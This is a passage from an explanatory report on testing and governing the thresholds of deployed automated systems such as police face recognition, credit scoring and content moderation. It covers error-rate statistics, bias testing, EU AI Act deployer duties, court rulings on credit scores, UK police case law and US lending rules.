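The force's own record, however, shows far fewer false alerts than the laboratory's rate predicts. At that rate, with a threshold of 55 and a list of 2,000, the first 2.6 million faces should have produced about 50 false alerts, but they produced four. One likely reason is that most people in Essex are white, and no white volunteer caused a false alert at that threshold. If the extra false alerts from lowering the threshold to 51 were equally rare, there would be fewer than one for every three extra correct alerts, and the change would look sensible.

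Lowering the threshold would also narrow one inequality and widen another. In the laboratory's test, moving from 55 to 45 cut the gap in hit rates between Black and white men from about 8 percentage points to 5. But it raised the false alert rate for Black women from 0.83% to 5.02%, while the rate for white women stayed at zero. Since a false alert can send an officer to an innocent person, it is reasonable to keep the threshold at 55 until the force has tested the updated software. The low hit rate in Chelmsford is a better reason to check the cameras than to lower the threshold.

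### How to test a deployment

The steps below start with the cheapest. They also work for systems other than face recognition.

1. **Record the settings.** Besides the threshold, the software version and the list, the record should include the position and lenses of the cameras and any minimum image size. For a chat service, it should include the system prompt and any filters. Without this record, nobody can tell whether a test result still applies.

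2. **Replay stored data at other settings.** Essex did this after its first false alert. It ran the day's footage again with the same watchlist of 1,322 people and a threshold of 40. The software flagged nine people instead of five, and staff thought the extra four looked like people on the list whom the cameras had missed. They may have been too generous. At the laboratory's rate for that threshold, 39,401 faces and a list of that length should produce about eight false alerts, so some of the four could have been lookalikes. Nobody had stopped them to find out. A replay shows reliably which cases a new setting would flag, but not which of them are right. A social media company can do better by replaying a month of posts at a new threshold and asking reviewers to judge a sample of those whose outcome changed, without telling them which setting removed which post.

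3. **Send known people or items through the live system.** A force can put volunteers on a special watchlist, as in the Cambridge study, and send others who aren't on any list. It should use old custody-style photographs if its real list does. A lender can submit invented applications with identical finances but different immigration status, which would quickly have exposed Earnest's exclusion rule. A platform can post harmless and banned test items in every language it moderates, then appeal against the removals. Staff should stop each test case before it harms anyone.

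4. **Break the results down by group.** The deployer should report the size of each gap and its margin of error as well as whether it is significant. Each group should also pass through the same places at the same times, to avoid the problem that arose at Piccadilly Circus.

5. **Follow each case to its final outcome.** The 173 alerts after Essex's restart led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, which relies on an announcement by Corsight. A force would also need to know how many of those arrests led to charges, and what happened to the other people its officers stopped. One entry in Essex's log records no incorrect alerts but one incorrect intervention. If that isn't a clerical error, the software was right and the officers still approached the wrong person, which a test of the model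 would never show.

6. **Retest after each change.** A new algorithm, lens or type of picture can undo an earlier result. The test can be small if the change is small. A rule that rejects thumbnails needs a few thumbnails, but an algorithm that Corsight says treats groups more equally needs volunteers from each group. The ethics committee recommended a plan for regular tests, with most weight on what suits people in Essex.

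Deployers can skip some of this when little is at stake. A shop that uses a chat model to suggest recipes doesn't need 188 actors, but it could still try a few hundred real questions, including some from people with allergies, each time it changes the model or the instructions.

### How little zero errors prove

Before launching its system in 2024, Essex tested it for two days with police officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities, and saw no false alerts at a threshold of 45. The laboratory's much larger test produced 48 false alerts at the same threshold.

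A simple formula shows how much a clean result can prove. If the true error rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If 100 trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time.

In the National Physical Laboratory's Cognitec test, none of the 3,914 searches for people outside the database returned anyone at a threshold of 0.90. If the searches were independent, the true rate of false matches could still be up to about 0.08%. But the searches used pictures of only 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one picture will probably resemble the same stranger in another. If each person counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 0.75%.

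| What counts as one trial | Trials without an error | Highest plausible rate | False results in 12,500 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A search | 3,914 | 0.08% | 10 |
| A person | 401 | 0.75% | 94 |

The last column assumes that half of the police's 25,000 monthly searches are for people outside the database, and does not account for the real database being much larger. The true figure is probably between those in the two rows, because different pictures of one person give some new information but not as much as pictures of different people. The Corsight test shows how heavily false alerts can concentrate on a few people. At a threshold of 55, all seven false alerts came from three people, and at 60, both came from the same person.

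The limits are much looser for individual groups. The tests included 60 Black women, so even if none of them set off a false alert, the false alert rate among Black women could still be 5%.

A single false alert also leaves the true rate very uncertain. When British Transport Police had scanned 330,000 faces with one false alert, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one in 59,000 to one in 13 million. Essex has scanned 353,000 faces since the restart without a false alert, which makes any rate above about one in 118,000 unlikely. That supports the view that false alerts are rarer on the streets of Essex than the laboratory's results suggest. Essex's record doesn't show how the rate differs between ethnic groups, because the force doesn't record the ethnicity of passers-by.

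To show that false alerts are rarer than one in 1,000 for a particular group, a force would need about 3,000 people from that group to walk past the camera without a false alert. Few forces could afford to recruit that many. A longer list helps, as in the laboratory's tests, because comparing one volunteer with 180,000 photographs gives as many chances for a false match as comparing 90 volunteers with 2,000. But a longer list provides no information about the faces of people who never took part. A force that can pay for 600 walks past the camera will learn more about false alerts from 600 people walking past once than from 60 people walking past ten times each.

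## Assigning responsibility for the settings

A test that shows a threshold is wrong changes nothing unless somebody has the power and the duty to act on the result. That person can be hard to identify when several organisations share a system. The Home Office installed the face-search software in the Police National Database, the police chiefs' council chose its threshold, and individual forces ran the searches. The Home Office had draft findings of bias about six months before the police chiefs heard about them.

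The EU has written detailed rules on dividing such duties between organisations, although most of them don't apply yet.

### The deployer's duties in the EU

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and police work. Before selling one, the provider must do a conformity assessment to show that the system meets these requirements, and write instructions for use.

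The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the regulator and stop using the system.

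Article 26 doesn't mention thresholds and limits them mainly by requiring deployers to follow the provider's instructions. Deployers must therefore comply if the instructions say "use at 0.64 or above", but can choose their own threshold if the instructions say "adjust to suit your needs". Watchlists are covered slightly better, because deployers must ensure that the input data they control is relevant and representative enough. That would probably rule out blurred watchlist pictures like Rite Aid's.

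Police who run a face search after a crime will need approval from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours at the latest. But the first identification of a suspect is exempt if it rests on objective facts linked to the offence, and this exemption probably covers many searches that start with a CCTV picture. Police also can't make a decision with harmful legal effects based solely on a match. This rule is weaker than Detroit's, because an officer who adds a lineup built around the same match could argue that the decision is no longer based solely on the match.

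Some deployers must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Article 27, as given in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires them to describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. They must send the results to the regulator and update the assessment when something changes. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance, so an ordinary shop with face-recognition cameras would be exempt.

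A lender could meet every item on that list without stating its cut-off. The EU's AI Office has to produce a template for these assessments and could easily add a line for each setting, with the error rates the deployer expects.

### Which duties apply now

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready.

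| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, including most live police face recognition in public places | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff in learning about AI | 2 February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 25 to 27 for uses such as policing, hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
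| Articles 25 to 27 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Even after those dates, the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to later copies of the same model. A lender could therefore buy a scoring system in 2029 that first went on sale in November 2027, and the rules would apply to neither the lender nor the provider. The lender could probably also move the cut-off without losing the exemption, since that hardly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

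The 2026 amendments also removed one excuse for not testing. Under strict safeguards, deployers may now use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for and correct bias when no other data would do, but they aren't required to.

Content moderation isn't on the high-risk list. The EU's Digital Services Act covers it instead, and doesn't let platforms decide users' appeals by automated means alone.

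### When a deployer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's much heavier duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, repurposes another system for a high-risk use, or makes a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if it wasn't foreseen in the original conformity assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose.

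It is unclear whether moving a threshold can count. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants. Its staff use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off. The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may change. Schnurr leaves the question open and asks for official guidance.

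Whether a change to a cut-off counts as substantial should depend on what the provider tested. Suppose the provider tested the system with cut-offs between 60 and 80 and recorded that range in its assessment. A retailer that moved from 75 to 65 would be making a change the provider foresaw. A move to 40 would fall outside the range, and the retailer should have to show that the system still works at that setting. Treating every change as substantial would be a mistake, because deployers would avoid correcting bad cut-offs for fear of becoming providers.

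Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the original assessment, and that this choice determines who bears the cost of later changes. A provider might declare a range of 0 to 100 to please its customers. Regulators could prevent this by asking for test results at both ends of the range.

### The credit agency that said it didn't decide

EU data protection law already applies and has raised a harder question about who is responsible. A German woman, known in the case as OQ, was refused a loan after SCHUFA gave the lender a negative report on her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

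The law allows a computer alone to make a decision that seriously affects someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. SCHUFA argued that a score is only information. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

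The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender counted as making a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The Court also relied on evidence that lenders almost always refused applicants with low scores, according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorises this kind of scoring, the law firm Michalsons reports.

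The result is fair to borrowers but awkward for agencies, because an agency's legal position now depends on a setting its customers control. If one bank refuses everyone below a fixed score and another treats the score as one factor among many, the same score counts as a decision at the first bank but may be only information at the second. The agency therefore has to find out how its customers use its scores.

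A low score and a refusal can go together without one causing the other, since people with low scores often have low incomes too. A better test of "draws strongly" would be to take a sample of refused applications, raise only the score to a passing level, and have loan officers who don't know about the change decide them again. If they approve 90% of them, the score was decisive, whereas an approval rate of 20% would mean that other facts explain most of the refusals.

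The ruling leaves the lender responsible for its cut-off. A lender also shouldn't escape responsibility by having an employee sign each refusal. If the employee almost never departs from the score, the lender still draws strongly on it.

### Explaining a refusal

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that someone in her position can ask for an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). A company that says the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or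 court, which weighs the two sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

A customer who is refused despite a good score can't make sense of the decision unless she also knows the cut-off. The agency can explain how it reached the score, but only the phone company may know which scores it accepts. A useful explanation would combine the two, for example by telling her that she scored 610, that the company required 640, and that an old unpaid bill had lowered her score by 50 points.

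### What British courts and regulators ask of the police

Britain is outside the AI Act and has no law specifically for police face recognition. Police forces are accountable mainly under human rights, data protection and equality law. The Court of Appeal applied all three in 2020, when it ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Ed Bridges.

The force's rules on watchlists and locations were too vague to give the interference with privacy a proper legal basis. Its data protection assessment was defective because the force wrongly assumed that this legal basis existed. The force also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, which it had a duty to do even though the judges had no clear evidence of bias.

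The software's manufacturer had refused to reveal details of its training data, for commercial reasons. The court thought this understandable, but held that the force couldn't pass its equality duty to anyone else. A public body that buys a system it can't examine therefore has to test it, have someone independent test it, or do without it.

South Wales Police lost because of flaws in its rules and checks, which a force can fix. The court did not find its use of the cameras disproportionate. The Metropolitan Police's later policy survived Thompson and Carlo's challenge partly because it linked the watchlist, the location and the purpose.

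The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has since audited how five forces run these systems from day to day. It asked for clear senior oversight, training, and staff who understand their responsibilities. It also wanted records of where personal information comes from and who receives it, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO has said its 107 recommendations are meant to guide every force that uses the technology.

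The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) recommends that all police forces routinely test for bias from the make-up of a watchlist, as well as from the software's design or training data. A force can't answer a complaint about its watchlist by showing that the model tested well.

Responsibility is also spreading to more people. Some police forces are testing face recognition that an officer starts during a street stop, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. One authorising officer decides when and where to use a camera van, whereas every patrol officer with a phone chooses whom to scan. The force therefore needs a log of each scan and someone to read it.

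The government consulted on a new law between December 2025 and February 2026. The Home Office's *Options assessment* proposed moving oversight to a new body, and the government has since announced an independent watchdog. The existing duties continue until Parliament passes a law. The ICO wants any new rules to add to data protection law rather than replace it. This seems right, because a watchdog for police cameras would not oversee a shop's watchlist.

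### American lenders after the 2026 rule

In US lending, the law has moved the other way. Disparate impact is the legal theory that a company can be liable for a rule that treats everyone alike on paper but, without a good enough reason, hurts one group more. Cut-offs and exclusion rules are often rules of this kind.

In April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to move away from the theory of disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces the main federal law against discrimination in lending, proposed a rule that November and finalized it in April 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Since 21 July 2026, the bureau's official position has been that the law doesn't cover disparate impact. Its inspectors had already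 stopped looking for disparate impact and were seeking direct evidence of deliberate discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Disparate impact is still grounds for liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. The same cut-off can therefore create a legal risk for a mortgage but not for a car loan, or in one state but not in another. The Massachusetts attorney general brought the state's case against Earnest, and other states can do the same.

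Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warns that the courts may not accept the bureau's reading. A lender that stops testing its cut-offs now would have no evidence to defend them if a court rejected that reading. Testing is also useful whatever the law requires, because it identifies reliable borrowers whom the lender is turning away.

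### Naming an owner for each setting

None of these laws contains a complete list of who should decide what. A deployer can write its own, naming one owner for each setting and a second person who must approve changes.

| Setting | Owner | Second approver | What should prompt a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face-match threshold | Senior officer responsible for the system | Adviser who has seen the error rates for each group | New software or a much larger database |
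| Watchlist | Officer who authorises the deployment | Officer from outside the operation | One picture matches several people |
| Lending cut-off | Head of credit risk | Head of fair lending | A retrained model or a change in defaults |
| Threshold for removing posts | Head of policy for that kind of content | Reviewer who speaks the language | A run of successful appeals |
| Rule for telling the police about a user | Head of user safety | Independent expert | Managers overrule a reviewer |

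The two approvers should worry about different mistakes. An officer whose superiors count arrests will tend to want a lower threshold, so the second approver should be someone who has to answer for false matches. When the police chiefs' council reversed its decision on the national database, the forces that complained about lost leads had a strong say, but the people at risk of a false match had none.

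The owner should also write down the reasons for the current value, so that a successor can see whether they still hold.

### Controlling changes

The size of a threshold change is a poor guide to its importance. With the Cognitec software, lowering the threshold by 0.05 added hardly any false results near the top of the scale but a great many further down. To judge a change, a deployer should rerun recent cases at the new threshold and count how many outcomes change, in total and for each group.

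Suppose a lender handles 10,000 applications a month and lets staff make any change that alters fewer than 1% of decisions without senior approval. Six changes in the same direction, each altering 0.9%, could together alter 540 decisions a month without that approval. The lender should therefore compare each new setting with the last one a senior person approved, rather than with the one in force the day before.

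Emergencies need a faster process. One named person could make a change immediately, provided it expires after a week unless a second person renews it. Meta called the lower thresholds it set in October 2023 temporary, but they were still in force two months later. The software should also block changes that lack the second approval, because a written rule is easy to ignore. In May 2025, somebody bypassed xAI's review process for Grok's instructions.

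Some settings in one AI system can change when another system is updated. Schnurr describes a hospital in which one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set its alarm threshold on the ward. When the first system's provider updates it, some patients may move from high risk to low risk and get a less sensitive alarm, although nobody has altered the alarm system. Each provider may be unaware that the other's product is involved, but the hospital knows, so it should record which settings depend on which systems and retest the alarms after each update.

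The developer and the staff who use the system should hear about a change before it takes effect. The log should record the threshold and software version with each decision. The EU requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which will often be too short. For example, the attack in Tumbler Ridge came eight months after OpenAI banned the killer's account. Earnest has to keep its underwriters' records for at least four years, which is a better standard for decisions that people may challenge in court.

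### Contracts and complaints

A developer can set limits in its contract, such as a minimum threshold, a minimum picture quality or a ban on certain uses. The most important limits are better built into the software, because the developer may never find out that a customer has broken the contract. For its own protection, the deployer should have the right to test the system, publish the results, and delay an update until it has checked that its old threshold still works.

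A contract between two companies does little for the person they harm. OQ learned from the agency that the lender had made the decision, but the lender didn't know how the agency had scored her. Whichever company tells someone about an unfavorable decision should accept the complaint and get the explanation from the other company by a fixed date. Staff should also count complaints by setting, because otherwise ten people may complain about the same exclusion rule and each get an answer without the person responsible for the rule learning of the problem.

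### What developers disclose and what they can see

Choosing a threshold doesn't require access to a system's code or training data, so deployers are only partly right if they object that the developer's secrecy keeps them from choosing safe settings. A large police force or bank could pay for tests like the National Physical Laboratory's, and small deployers could share the cost.

Testing is much less useful for rare faults, which a developer with hundreds of customers will see long before any single customer does. Here the deployers are right, and the developer should have to tell them about these faults. Under the AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must cover its accuracy and known risks. When a deployer becomes the provider, the 2026 amendments also require the original provider to disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and to give access for testing. The original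 provider can be fined if it doesn't comply.

However, the amendments contain a large exception. The original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A company selling a general chat model could put that sentence in its terms, and a customer who used the model to rank job applicants would take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the documents. That is fair if the developer doesn't want the business, but not if its sales staff are offering the model to recruitment agencies. Regulators should look at what a developer sells as well as what its terms forbid.

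Developers often can't see how customers use a model that anyone can download, or software on a police force's own computers. The same claim is much less convincing for a service that runs on the developer's own machines. OpenAI's systems flagged an individual user's account for violence, so a company like that can also notice when a business customer is sorting thousands of CVs.

According to the reasons given for the EU's new ban on AI-made sexual images, providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a website, should do more to follow up misuse than those that release a model openly.

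Developers can also ask customers for a monthly report giving the software version, the threshold, the number of alerts and the number that proved wrong. The report would contain no faces or names, and it would show a developer which customers were running its system far outside the tested range. After its first false alert, Essex Police got Corsight to reconfigure the software. The fix later failed, but Corsight could attempt it only because Essex Police had told it about the problem.
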